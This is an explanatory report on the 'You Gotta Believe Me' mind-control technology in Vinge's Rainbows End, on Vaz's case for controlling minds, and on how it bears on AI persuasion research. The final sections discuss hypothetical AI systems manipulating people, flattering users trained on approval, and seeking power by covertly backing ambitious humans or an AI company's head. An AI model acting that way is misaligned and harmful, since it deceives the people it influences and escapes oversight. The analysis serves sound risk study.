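# YGBM, the "You Gotta Believe Me" technology in Vernor Vinge's Rainbows End, and the debate on AI persuasion

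## What is YGBM, and what happens with it in Rainbows End?

YGBM, short for "You Gotta Believe Me", is a technology in Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* (2006) for making people believe or want whatever its controller chooses. Vinge (1944–2024) was an American science-fiction author and, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*, a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000 to write full-time. *Rainbows End* won the Hugo Award for best novel in 2007. It is set in 2025, mostly in San Diego, in a world where people wear networked clothes and contact lenses that lay computer imagery over whatever they look at. MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* (2006) treated the book as a guess at where tools like Wikipedia and Google might go in two decades. YGBM is part of the novel's spy plot.

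In this report, persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or not. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, often without the person knowing. Mind control gives the victim whatever belief or desire the controller chooses, and the victim's judgement plays no part. Epistemic security is a society's ability to keep forming accurate beliefs while someone is trying to corrupt them.

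The abbreviation first comes up in a conversation between spies, where the narrator calls it "a bit of science-fiction jargon from the turn of the century". Vinge names no earlier story there, and it is unclear from the line whether he borrowed the phrase or invented both the phrase and its history. The narrator then remarks that weak, social forms of YGBM "drove all human history". Scholars in the story had studied irresistible persuasion for over a century, it had been a credible technological goal for thirty years, and some version had worked in controlled laboratory settings for ten. The story is set in 2025, so these fictional laboratory successes began around 2015. The remark about history needs some care because the narration in this chapter stays close to the thoughts of Alfred Vaz, the Indian spymaster who has secretly built the device. Vaz has a strong motive to see it as a stronger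 form of something people have always done to each other.

### The virus and the advertisement

The device works in two stages, months apart. The prologue of Vinge's *Rainbows End* shows its one field test.

The first step is infection with a pseudomimivirus, whose genome is enormous for a virus and so has plenty of room for engineering. Some years earlier, a cult called New Sunrise had turned such a virus into a plague, and harmless descendants of that plague still circulate worldwide. On 18 July, the European Center for Defense Against Disease (CDD) records what looks like another of these. It causes practically no symptoms, and nobody has any reason to worry about it.

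The trigger comes on 20 September, at a football match between Greece and Pakistan in Lahore. At half-time the stadium displays briefly show an advertisement for a dating service. Fine lines overlap in its background, creating a distracting shimmer called a moiré pattern. People who have had the July 18 virus see the advertisement and want honeyed nougat.

A thirty-second advertisement for honeyed nougats, shown during the same half-time, is a decoy that is easy to mistake for the trigger. It has no more effect than a dull advertisement normally has. It runs so that a jump in nougat sales will seem to have an obvious cause.

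The match also suits the trigger, which has to reach every infected person at once. Advertising in this world normally goes to each viewer separately, but everyone watching the Greece–Pakistan series still sees the same advertisements. Vinge does not explain in the prologue how a virus could tie a pattern of lines to a particular sweet. In later chapters, the research takes place in a part of the San Diego laboratories labelled for the molecular biology of cognition, and mice are the test animals.

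Günberk Braun, the European intelligence officer who uncovers the test, at first takes it for a new way of delivering disease. An attacker could quietly infect a population and then blind or kill the carriers on command, one person by email or billions by broadcast. The nougat craving would then be a harmless stand-in for a lethal symptom. His analysts change their minds after reviewing the evidence, because the craving was far more specific than a test of remote triggering required. Whoever ran the test also had a nougat advertisement ready as cover, so they must have known in advance exactly which desire the pattern would produce. Vaz accurately describes the match as a test of two inventions at once: a dormant infection that a broadcast can set off, and a way of choosing what the infected person will then want.

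To make people believe something, rather than just crave a sweet, Vaz still needs what the novel calls higher semantic control, the power to impose specific meanings such as an instruction or a conviction. He tells his colleagues that the unknown enemy could have it in as little as a year. Privately, he expects to have it himself in another year or so. With it, he could reliably control the people immediately around him. To control everyone else, he would spread a new infection across whole populations and then arrange a few transmissions that the entire world would watch. This would repeat the procedure of the nougat test, which showed that the delivery worked, with a larger audience and a richer message. Vaz wants this control because he thinks nothing else will stop people from destroying the world.

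### How the test almost went unnoticed

Braun finds the test through two pieces of luck, the first of which involves a different virus. On 23 July, schoolchildren in Algiers use antibody data collected on public transport to announce, correctly, that a respiratory epidemic is crossing the Mediterranean. The epidemic turns out to be another harmless pseudomimivirus and fades within weeks, but the CDD's failure to detect it alarms European intelligence, which sends Braun to overhaul the agency. He runs surprise drills in which its staff must respond to increasingly strange threats.

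During the match, nougat sales jump three minutes after the nougat advertisement, and marketing analysts report the spike within the hour. Millions of hobbyists search the thirty-second advertisement for subliminal content and find none. They also notice that the delay and suddenness of the surge do not resemble a normal response to advertising, which was the real clue. By evening they have dismissed the surge as a coincidence, reasoning that anyone who watches trillions of things will see one-in-a-million events.

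That reasoning is statistically sound. The hobbyists went wrong because they kept studying the advertisement they were meant to study, and because they had no way of knowing which viruses people in the audience had caught. Braun half agrees with them. On a whim he makes the nougat affair the subject of his next drill, and the CDD runs experiments that the public could not easily run. Its staff show the nougat advertisement to small groups and find no connection with the surge. They try the other half-time publicity, and the dating-service advertisement occasionally produces an interest in nougats. The effect is no stronger in people with antibodies to the July 23 virus, which had embarrassed the CDD. But people who had the July 18 virus, which the CDD had reported correctly and forgotten, want nougat after seeing the dating-service advertisement.

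Braun keeps the result from the disease agencies and traces the virus to its probable source, the biotechnology laboratories in San Diego. He suspects a great power, perhaps the United States. He asks for help from Alfred Vaz, who runs a nameless department of India's External Intelligence Agency and is a hero to the best officers of the Indo-European Alliance (a bloc that includes the European Union, India and Japan). Braun does not know that Vaz is responsible for the virus. Three years earlier, Vaz had set up his project in the San Diego laboratories without telling the Americans or his allies.

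### Rabbit and the raid on the laboratories

Vaz cannot dismiss the evidence, so he agrees with it and takes charge of the investigation. He, Braun and Keiko Mitsuri of Japanese intelligence meet in Barcelona to hire an outsider known only as Rabbit, who appears as a cartoon rabbit in a top hat and is known for bringing together the right people to solve hard problems. They let Rabbit believe they are South American drug lords who want free access to a large life-sciences laboratory for a short time. Rabbit will supply local people to plant inspection devices, and if anything goes wrong, the operation will be traceable only to Rabbit. Vaz privately plans to falsify the data from his part of the laboratories so that his colleagues find nothing wrong and the work can continue.

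Rabbit's recruits are a handful of ageing academics around the university library. The most important is Robert Gu, a famous poet who has recovered from Alzheimer's disease through a new treatment but lost his talent. Rabbit promises to restore it. In return, Robert must, among other things, leave a small grey box in the family bathroom, supposedly to collect harmless biometric data on his daughter-in-law Alice, a leading American security analyst. Robert suspects the offer but accepts it. After placing the box, he reflects that "Credibility is not important if the victim wants to believe." Rabbit persuades the recruits by finding out what each of them desperately wants, without using a virus.

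On the night of the raid, Rabbit stages a mock war at the library between two enormous fan communities. It draws an audience of more than two hundred million and, more usefully for the raid, pulls the night staff out of the laboratories. Robert and his friends go in through old tunnels and place the devices. Alice, who is monitoring the region for Homeland Security, collapses at the crucial moment. An officer investigating afterwards describes the method as "a network attack on a bio-prepped victim". Vinge does not call this YGBM, but like the nougat test, it involves a covert biological preparation followed by a signal.

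At first the doctored data come through as Vaz wants, and Braun reports that the laboratories look innocent. But Robert's thirteen-year-old granddaughter Miri has followed him to the campus with her friend Juan. Vaz, who has come to San Diego to run the operation in person, knocks Juan unconscious, while Miri escapes into the tunnels. Vaz also pulls out the cable that lets Rabbit see the laboratories, but Rabbit gets back in through the alliance's own network. Rabbit compares the outgoing data with what the underground instruments are recording and finds that they do not match. Rabbit realises that Vaz is hiding something, probably YGBM, rather than looking for something. Rabbit spends about two seconds considering a call to the American authorities, then decides to steal the technology because it would be fun.

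Braun and Mitsuri see only that Rabbit has broken into their operation. Braun stops it the only way he can, by revoking the credentials of Credit Suisse, one of the ten largest issuers of the digital certificates that every networked machine depends on. Trains and aircraft across Europe come to a halt, and Rabbit gradually loses its access. Its image in the laboratories stops moving. After a silence, it faintly says "help" and vanishes.

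Vaz now tries to save what he can. His team begins destroying the hidden laboratory while packing several hundred of its mice for a launcher that will throw them to Guatemala. It also packs 300,000 fruit flies as a diversion. Robert and Miri aren't fooled and reach the mice, but an improvised gas leaves them too confused to remember why they came. The United States Marines, commanded that night by Bob Gu, Robert's son and Alice's husband, finally stop the shipment. The laboratory systems keep reporting that everything is sealed, but Bob's own sensors show the launcher charging, and he has lasers burn it out from above. He fears that the laboratory is a germ factory, and nothing in the scene suggests that he has heard of YGBM.

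### What happens to Vaz and to his device

The novel's ending leaves a good deal open. Boing Boing (2007) reported that Vinge had put the book online as a free download, so anyone can check this.

Vaz gets out of the building, telling himself that his influence at the agency might let him survive and try again, and hides among the Bollywood film crew that is his cover. Through one surviving camera he sees Robert pinned beside a flow of molten rock, but he cannot see Miri. He breaks his silence to ask where she is. Robert says she is lying there unconscious, and Vaz says he is sorry and falls silent again. In his last thoughts in the book, he believes he has accomplished nothing that night except to destroy good people, and he does not know how he could safely save Robert and Miri. Robert holds the rock back with his arm, which burns to the bone, until Zulfikar Sharif, a graduate student whose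 online identity Rabbit had been borrowing, gets help to them. The closing chapters mention scandals in the Indian, European and Japanese intelligence services, but Vinge never says whether they brought Vaz down.

The technology fares worse than its maker, though it may not be gone. The lasers destroy the launcher and the mice inside it, and molten rock covers most of the remaining batch. Before the rock arrives, Miri pulls a few mice loose and lets them run, and the book does not mention them again. Knowledge of YGBM also survives. Braun and Mitsuri suspected YGBM before the raid began, and their services presumably still have the analysis of the nougat test. The American officer who spoke of the attack on Alice calls the technique far too interesting to ignore.

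### Is Rabbit an AI?

Several people in the novel suspect that Rabbit is an AI, but nobody ever finds out. In Barcelona, Braun first guesses that Rabbit is a show-off of about fourteen. Weeks later he and Mitsuri tell Vaz that it may not be human at all. Mitsuri says its abilities are too broad and its work too good, and that American military researchers had expected a machine mind to be childish, as Rabbit is. She wonders whether pieces of an abandoned Pentagon project have been growing on the internet. Braun doubts that, but he takes seriously a colleague's view that AI will emerge without any institution trying to make it. Vaz laughs and calls AI monsters a twentieth-century bogeyman. Other analysts favour the theory that Rabbit is China.

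Vinge teases the reader in the passages told from Rabbit's point of view. Rabbit has "grown" over the past twelve weeks, and a grin spreads across its "concept of face". But like the "lesser beings" it compares itself with, it needs to sleep on hard problems.

The attack on Rabbit's certificates should have helped show whether Rabbit was a human or an AI. The narrator explains that a human would lose every file but keep a memory, while an AI would be left with nothing. In the epilogue Carlos Rivera, one of the recruits, has been cured of a neurological condition, much as Rabbit had promised him, and he suspects that Rabbit is lying low. Robert wonders whether Rabbit was some sort of trickster god. If Rabbit did survive, the narrator's reasoning makes it slightly more likely that Rabbit was human. But Rabbit had other certificates to fall back on, and Rivera admits that the cure might be a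 coincidence.

The book is much clearer about the origin of YGBM, which was Vaz's project from the start. He ran the nougat test before he hired Rabbit, and Rabbit only guessed what was in the laboratories on the night of the raid.

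## Is Vaz's argument for mind control sound?

Vaz's argument starts from a real problem, and much of it would persuade people who don't want to control anyone. Its weakest claims are that nothing else can save the world and that the device would stay in good hands, and he hardly defends either. Vinge presents the argument in the first chapter as Vaz's private thoughts at the old fortress of Montjuïc in Barcelona. Vaz has just met Braun and Mitsuri there to hire Rabbit, and he hasn't told them any of this.

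### Vaz's argument and Braun's fear

Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Weapons of mass killing keep getting cheaper. In the twentieth century only a couple of nations could destroy the world. By the 2010s regional and racial hate groups could get such weapons, and by 2025 so can cults and small criminal gangs.
2. Soon anyone "having a bad hair day" could have a weapon that ends the world. Vaz counts a dozen lines of research that might lead there.
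3. The weapons are an unintended product of free, educated, creative people, who are also the source of the civilised world's wealth.
4. Stopping their work would therefore destroy much of what is worth saving.
5. Security, diplomacy and luck have held off disaster so far, but they cannot do so for ever.
6. Someone who controls what people want could leave them creative and remove the wish to destroy.
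7. So YGBM, in the right hands, is humanity's only hope of surviving the century.

Vaz never spells out step 4, but he needs it. Without it, governments could ban the dangerous research instead. He looks forward to a world under "adult supervision" for the first time in history, taking for granted that he is the adult and everyone else is a child.

An hour or so earlier, Braun told Vaz that YGBM could be "the end of history", meaning the end of all striving for good against evil. Braun is thinking of the device in an enemy's hands, so he has not really answered Vaz. But his reasoning also applies to a kindly controller, because if one person chooses what everybody wants, nobody else is striving for anything. Vaz thinks Braun has the truth backwards, and he could add that extinction would end all striving too. Both men could be right about the outcome they fear, so it matters whether other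 outcomes are possible.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed a more careful version of Vaz's worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

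Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines that anyone could instead build one from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but among billions, a few would destroy a city out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, and no threat of punishment would stop all of them. Vaz's people with a bad hair day are what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", those who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

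The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of inventions will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes drastically. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, while Vaz is much surer that it is true.

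Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise such a world:

- restricting technological development;
- changing the spread of human motives;
- extremely effective preventive policing;
- effective global governance.

Bostrom agrees with Vaz that a general halt to invention would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, though he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective technologies. He also expects little from changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from weapons like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to wreck civilisation with a weapon that does not yet exist. It might be a thousand, a hundred or one, and Bostrom treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers helps only in the few cases where the original number would have been enough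 and half of it would not. By the same reasoning, even a hundredfold cut would remove only about a third to two-thirds of the risk, and the number would have to fall to zero if one attacker is enough.

Bostrom makes an exception for re-engineering human nature across the entire world, which is close to what Vaz proposes. Vaz can therefore accept Bostrom's doubts about ordinary persuasion and reply that YGBM is not ordinary. But his plan requires every person to catch the infection and then see the broadcast, and a cult hiding in a failed state could easily miss both. Vaz could use the people he does control to hunt for the rest, but then he would be relying on policing to complete the plan.

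Some dangers would also remain even if Vaz had complete control of people's motives. In 1954 American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom uses the case to introduce technologies that destroy their inventors by accident. Vaz believes that creative people produce terrible things "in all innocence", and he wants to keep them creative. Removing their wish to do harm would not stop them from making mistakes like the one about lithium.

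### Is there really no other hope?

Vinge supplies much evidence against Vaz. Each time more people gained the means of mass killing, somebody found a response that didn't involve controlling minds. From the fortress, Vaz looks down on a freight harbour where physical and cryptographic checks certify that no container holds a nuclear weapon or a plague. When hate groups gained the means to kill on a mass scale, governments dealt with the legitimate grievances behind them, partly through Vaz's own efforts. Mitsuri's work against the cults has saved millions of lives. No city has been lost for more than five years, and the lawless and poor parts of the world shrink every year.

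Vaz regards these as "happy miracles", and he has a point. A long run of successes does not show that another will follow, especially if each new threat puts the weapons in more hands. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) comes closer to Vaz. He expects that people will one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for catastrophic harm, and that artificial superintelligence would speed up their discovery. But he also points out that violence has fallen over the past four centuries while individuals gained power, which he credits to better cooperation and institutions.

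Nielsen does not discuss *Rainbows End* or YGBM, and mentions Vinge mainly for his writing on the Singularity. But he briefly considers changing human values, genes or minds so that people would be no more likely to create such a recipe than a worker ant is to kill its queen. He remarks that this "solution" may be worse than the problem.

Bostrom puts more weight on policing and global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review the recordings and can send someone to intervene. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could have very serious downsides and does not try to weigh them all. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) asks whether surveillance could catch catastrophic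 threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He suggests adding outside oversight and dividing the work among parties with different motives.

That may prove impossible, and Nielsen later calls it an idea of last resort. Still, people under surveillance can hate it, organise against it and perhaps vote it out. Vaz could object that even with the great deal of surveillance his world already has, Braun needed extraordinary luck to notice a secret weapons test. But the test was Vaz's own, and he is one of the people trusted to do the watching. His conduct shows that those people need oversight too, which is a poor argument for giving one of them control of everybody's mind.

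### Making people better without telling them

Philosophers have debated a milder proposal similar to Vaz's, called moral enhancement, which means using drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical methods to make people behave better. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu started from nearly the same premises as Vaz in their 2008 paper *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*. They argued that harming people is easier than helping them, and that science gives more and more people the means to do enormous harm. They concluded that if safe moral enhancements ever became available, there would be strong reasons to make them obligatory, because the people who most needed them would be the least likely to volunteer.

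In 2012, Savulescu and Persson described a thought experiment even closer to YGBM, called the God Machine. This imaginary computer monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when somebody is about to do something gravely wrong, such as murder. That person then changes their mind and never notices the interference. They accept that this takes away some freedom, but hold that freedom is one value among several.

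In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert* (2019), Parker Crutchfield argues only that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be covert too. He treats a compulsory programme as a matter of public health, and argues that a secret one would better serve the values of public health ethics, including liberty, equality and autonomy, than an open one. Secrecy also has a practical attraction, because people can't refuse a treatment they don't know about, whereas an open programme has to find and punish those who refuse.

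Crutchfield's argument is the nearest thing to a scholarly defence of Vaz's method, but it does not justify Vaz. He would have to show that enhancement should be compulsory, which Crutchfield does not need to do. A public health programme also normally belongs to an institution with rules and more than one person in charge, whereas Vaz has hidden his from his own allies. Moral enhancement would at most make people kinder or more self-controlled, and they would still decide what to do, but higher semantic control would let Vaz choose their specific beliefs.

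In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), John Harris makes the argument that Braun only hints at. Harris borrows from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that people must be free to fall. He argues that someone who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right, and that the dispositions that lead to wickedness are often also necessary for a moral life. He would rather improve people's behaviour through education and reasoning.

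Harris's argument is strong against a controller who manages everyday conduct but much weaker against a device that stops only mass murder, because a person who used their freedom to kill everyone would end everyone else's freedom. If Vaz wanted a God Machine that blocked only that intention, it would be hard to reject his plan on Harris's grounds alone. But Vaz mentions no such limit, and he wants to be "in control".

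### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of ending the world. The chance that the world survives the year is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%.

Suppose that YGBM cuts each person's chance a hundredfold. If the controller were harmless, the yearly chance of survival would rise to about 99%. But YGBM also adds a chance, *q*, that the controller causes the catastrophe, so survival becomes 99% × (1 − *q*). This is higher than 37% as long as *q* is below about 63%, so in a world that dangerous, Vaz could improve the odds even if he were a serious risk himself.

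If the starting danger were a hundred times smaller, the world would already have a 99% chance of surviving each year. YGBM would then help only if *q* were below about 1%. Vaz's case therefore depends heavily on how close the world is to disaster, which he cannot measure, and on his own reliability, which he is badly placed to judge.

YGBM should also be compared with the best alternative, rather than with doing nothing. In the more dangerous world, policing that cut each person's chance only tenfold would raise yearly survival to about 90%. To beat that, Vaz would need *q* below about 9%. But he wants humanity to survive the century, and even with *q* at 1% a year, the chance of lasting 75 years under YGBM would be about 22%.

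The sum leaves out most of what Braun cares about. It counts a world of people who are controlled but content as a complete success, because everyone in it is alive. It gives no weight to the wrong of controlling people, or to any cruelty by the controller short of ending the world. It also assumes that the risk from the controller stays the same every year, though Vaz will age and somebody will inherit the device.

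### Vaz's best replies

Nobody could correct a controller who made a mistake. Even advisers whose minds Vaz left alone could restrain him only for as long as he allowed it, because he could change the mind of any adviser who became a nuisance. Vinge gives a small example of how correction ought to work. Before Mitsuri agrees to hire Rabbit, she asks Vaz and Braun what happens if they are both wrong about it. She insists on plans to destroy the operation, and on being ready to talk to the Americans if Rabbit becomes the greater threat. Vaz agrees at once, and privately assures himself that he can manage Rabbit. He turns out to be wrong about that, and he has made no similar plan in case he is wrong about himself.

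Vaz could not rely on people's consent afterwards. Even if they were grateful to him for saving their lives, their gratitude would be no evidence that he had done right, because he could make them grateful whatever he had done. He would do better to appeal to what people would have agreed to beforehand. Bostrom argues this way for surveillance, saying that even people who deeply distrust it would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. They might conceivably accept YGBM for the same reason, but then Vaz should ask at least some of them while they can still refuse.

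His excuse for not asking would be that secrecy is necessary. Bostrom describes a similar dilemma for the physicist Leo Szilard in the imagined world of easy nukes. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without explaining the danger, and explaining it spreads the dangerous idea. He nevertheless confides in Einstein, and they write to President Roosevelt. Vaz could confide in Braun and Mitsuri, who already know that YGBM is possible and have spent their careers preventing mass murder. He lies to them too, most likely because they would say no. He could say that spies lie for a living, and that all three are deceiving the Americans. But Vaz answers to nobody, while Braun and Mitsuri discuss the deception of the Americans with each other and seek clearance for it.

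Vaz's position as an investigator makes this worse. Nielsen recalls the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI announced in 2008 that it believed the attacker was Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence researcher who had helped to investigate the attacks. Some people who defend against a weapon gain the knowledge and access to use it. Vaz's plan would place the same kind of trust in him alone, and he could control everyone, including any investigators.

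Vaz's strongest reply is to the danger of theft. Laboratories have had some form of YGBM for ten years, so someone will perfect it, and he would rather it were him than a cult. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project reasoned the same way about Nazi Germany. As Bostrom notes, they carried on after Germany's defeat, and the Soviet Union, helped by spies, had its own bomb four years after the war. Vaz could hope to stop his rivals from catching up by taking control of them before they finished. But his first premise is that dangerous technologies keep getting cheaper, and he gives no reason to exempt YGBM. In time it would also reach cults and people who are just having a bad day. To keep it from them, he would have to suppress a whole branch of biology, along with the creative work he meant to protect.

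## How does YGBM bear on the debate about superhuman AI persuasion?

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change minds better than the best human persuaders can. Some people take it to mean something like YGBM, which could eventually give anyone any belief, but most arguments about AI concern much weaker influence. As an extreme case, YGBM helps separate two questions. One is whether an AI could say anything that would compel people to believe it. The other is whether an AI could do great harm with ordinary persuasion that is somewhat better than a human's, or far more plentiful.

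Part of the confusion is over what "superpersuasion" means. Some people who expect it from AI include blackmail, bribery, deception and drugs, while many of their listeners assume it means only talking. YGBM would qualify only in the wider sense, because it does not work through the content of a message alone. In the nougat test, the trigger broadcast worked only on people who had already caught the virus.

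### Who has cited YGBM?

Reviewers of *Rainbows End* mention YGBM as part of the plot, but no prominent argument about AI persuasion relies on it. People looking back on Vinge's work, or connecting it with modern AI, discuss other ideas. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), published in the month he died, credits the novel with predicting Uber-like micro-transactions and widely available wireless broadband. *LLMs Through the Eyes of Vinge* compares language models with the "Focused" workers of his earlier novel *A Deepness in the Sky*. A managed infection with a virus called mindrot lets these people work without distraction but takes away most of what makes them human. Focus closely resembles YGBM, but the comparison concerns the Focused workers' role as tireless analysts.

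For fictional examples of irresistible influence, writers have used the Imperius Curse from the Harry Potter books or *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel in which an image can wreck a programmer's brain.

In *Shaun Farrell interviews Vernor Vinge* (2006), Vinge explained Vaz's fear as one about cheap weapons and gave no hint that YGBM stood for AI. He imagined a fifty-dollar device that could kill everybody in a country, and credited the novelist John Brunner with an earlier version of the idea. He said he did not yet think such weapons were a big issue. Terrorism in 2006 frightened him less than the Cold War's tens of thousands of warheads had.

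Farrell also asked whether Rabbit was an AI. Vinge replied that the book contains no sure answer, and described Rabbit as an exaggeration of something more mundane in the story. Vaz and the Marines also achieve improbable things because large staffs and networks support them. Anyone who reads YGBM as a warning about AI therefore has to argue from the similarities between YGBM and AI.

### Harm without mind control

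In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), written two years before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI could do lasting damage to how societies think without being generally intelligent or having goals of its own. Kokotajlo, who later led the forecast *AI 2027*, lists six kinds of tool. Four extend things that already existed: software that analyses audiences, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and coaches that tell a human persuader what to say next.

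The other two are closer to Vinge's YGBM. One is a drug that makes people suggestible, which an attacker could slip into someone's drink before making a carefully coached request. The other is the Imperius Curse, Kokotajlo's name for an input that makes its target adopt a belief or even change sides in a war. He presumes it would not work on humans, but it might work on AIs, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and try enormous numbers of inputs until one succeeds.

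The drug resembles YGBM more closely, since it also prepares the victim's body before the message arrives. The Imperius Curse helps explain why Vaz needs that preparation. Nobody can copy a person and test a billion messages on the copy, but Vaz does not have to, because his virus gives everyone the same weakness and he knows in advance how to exploit it. An AI limited to words would have to find weaknesses that people already have.

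Kokotajlo thinks that it could find many, since it could learn from millions of conversations which tactic works on which kind of person. Even a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be valuable. He expects ideological movements to use such tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. Large movements would get the best tools because they have the most money and data, and the world might end up with fewer, stronger ideologies that rarely split. Societies would then be worse at noticing and solving problems, including those that AI creates. He doubts that the truth would win if every side had equally good tools, as some people hope.

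The piece ends with a very short story by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that illustrates how little mind control such influence requires. A general in 2030 learns that people are criticising a new rule. His machines start an online quarrel about how rules get made, which drowns out the criticism. That evening his teenage daughter, who has been reading the quarrel, says she isn't sure she trusts the process.

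Kokotajlo expected AI persuasion to progress slowly and defences against it to improve. He gave only a 5% chance that persuasion would prove more important than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. His evidence that things were already getting worse was weak, and consisted mostly of an impression that public reasoning had declined over the previous decade.

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, doubted that impression in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She thought people had probably exaggerated the effects of social media, and noted that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But she thought AI might be more persuasive, because friends and partners probably influence people far more than campaigns do, and an AI company, unlike a campaign, could give every voter a new friend.

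Barnes described three systems and estimated the chance that each would become possible at least a year before AIs could make long-term strategic plans, given about $100 million of dedicated work:

- An AI that people talk to for as long as they like, knowing that it may lie. Half of them come away trusting it above other sources for the next few days (15%).
- A companion that, after some months, influences half of its users about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would (30%).
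- An assistant so reliable on everyday matters that half of its users let it filter their news and advise them on questions they cannot check (30%).

She called these "very made-up numbers". Even the first system falls far short of YGBM, because it leaves half its audience unconvinced. Its effect also doesn't have to be permanent, as long as the system brings people back for another conversation before the effect wears off.

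Barnes was unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate risk. An AI that could plan better than any human might manipulate people as one way of gaining power, in which case the main problem would be its goals. She guessed that the separate risk from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as the risk from more standard alignment failures. But it could arise without anyone intending it, because a company that trains an AI on its customers' approval will tend to produce one that tells them what they want to hear. In the novel, Vaz develops YGBM deliberately. Something like YGBM appears only at the extreme end of Barnes's most pessimistic scenario, where a short video might be enough to "mind-hack" a person.

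### Could words alone compel belief?

The main sceptical argument comes from evolution. Our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them, so natural selection should have removed most of the easy ways to control a person. Barnes accepts this for short encounters with people we have no reason to trust. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* guesses that AI will therefore surpass humans at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, so persuasion above human ability is evidently possible, though this doesn't establish whether compulsion is.

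Past attempts to influence people give the sceptics some support. MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War programme of mind-control experiments, had little success, though Barnes suspects that the CIA ran it badly. Famous politicians usually rose in one set of circumstances and never repeated that success in others. Salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and making many attempts. Hypnosis depends mostly on people wanting the hypnotist to succeed.

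Sceptics add that skill may matter less in persuasion than in chess. Chess has fixed rules and clear results, so a stronger player can keep finding better moves. A persuader deals with unpredictable people who resist when they sense hostility, and more intelligence may add little beyond some point.

These are good arguments against an irresistible speech, but they would not reassure Braun, because an engineered virus bypasses the defences people evolved against liars. Vaz's victims do not have to trust him, want anything from him or even know that he exists.

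A physical cause can produce a belief that no evidence will shift. Some neurological patients believe that impostors have replaced their families, or that they themselves do not exist. Barnes thinks instilling a chosen belief would be much harder than instilling one of these "natural" delusions. Vaz has a similar difficulty, since he can already produce a craving but still lacks higher semantic control. Barnes also suggests that a person's sense of whom to trust may be close to the natural delusions and so easier to alter. A device that changed only this would deserve the name "You Gotta Believe Me", because its owner could then supply particular beliefs in ordinary speech.

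A common reply to the sceptics is that although no human can persuade everybody, every successful cult leader or politician persuades some people, and most people are susceptible to at least one of them. An AI that could imitate them all, and choose the right one for each listener, would be superhuman at persuasion even if it only did things that humans have already done.

The reply is plausible, though it assumes that an AI could copy whatever made these people effective. Charles Manson used drugs and power games on his followers as well as words, and the same words may work differently when they come from a frightening man, a child or an AI. Even if the copying succeeded, the AI would often get its way with most people, whereas Vaz wants something that never fails.

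### A small advantage might be enough

An AI seeking power might not have to persuade most people. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that it could help several ambitious humans at once and put more effort into whichever made progress. Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opening, and an AI could wait too. Twentieth-century dictators could order whole countries to build weapons and infrastructure, so influencing one such person would give an AI a lot of power. The head of an AI company might be an even better target, because the company's models write software that runs almost everywhere.

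The post is partly a reply to a friend who compared power to an efficient market, in which people notice new tricks and adapt to them. It answers that revolutions are common and that some dictators have kept power for life. It also cites "AI psychosis" as evidence that present systems can already recruit followers. In these cases, people become so attached to a chatbot or its ideas that they wreck their lives.

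Both examples have weaknesses. Most people with Lenin's ambitions fail, as the post concedes, and an AI that backed dozens of them would give the authorities dozens of chances to discover it. The people most vulnerable to chatbots so far are probably more mentally ill than average, which could make them unreliable in a delicate plot. Other humans would also have AI help. One reader suggests that if everybody became more persuasive, more people would compete for power, which might then spread out rather than concentrate. Still, only one attempt has to succeed, and the argument does not depend on any new discovery about the brain. The persuasion it describes is also much closer to Rabbit's work with a handful of well-chosen recruits than to YGBM.

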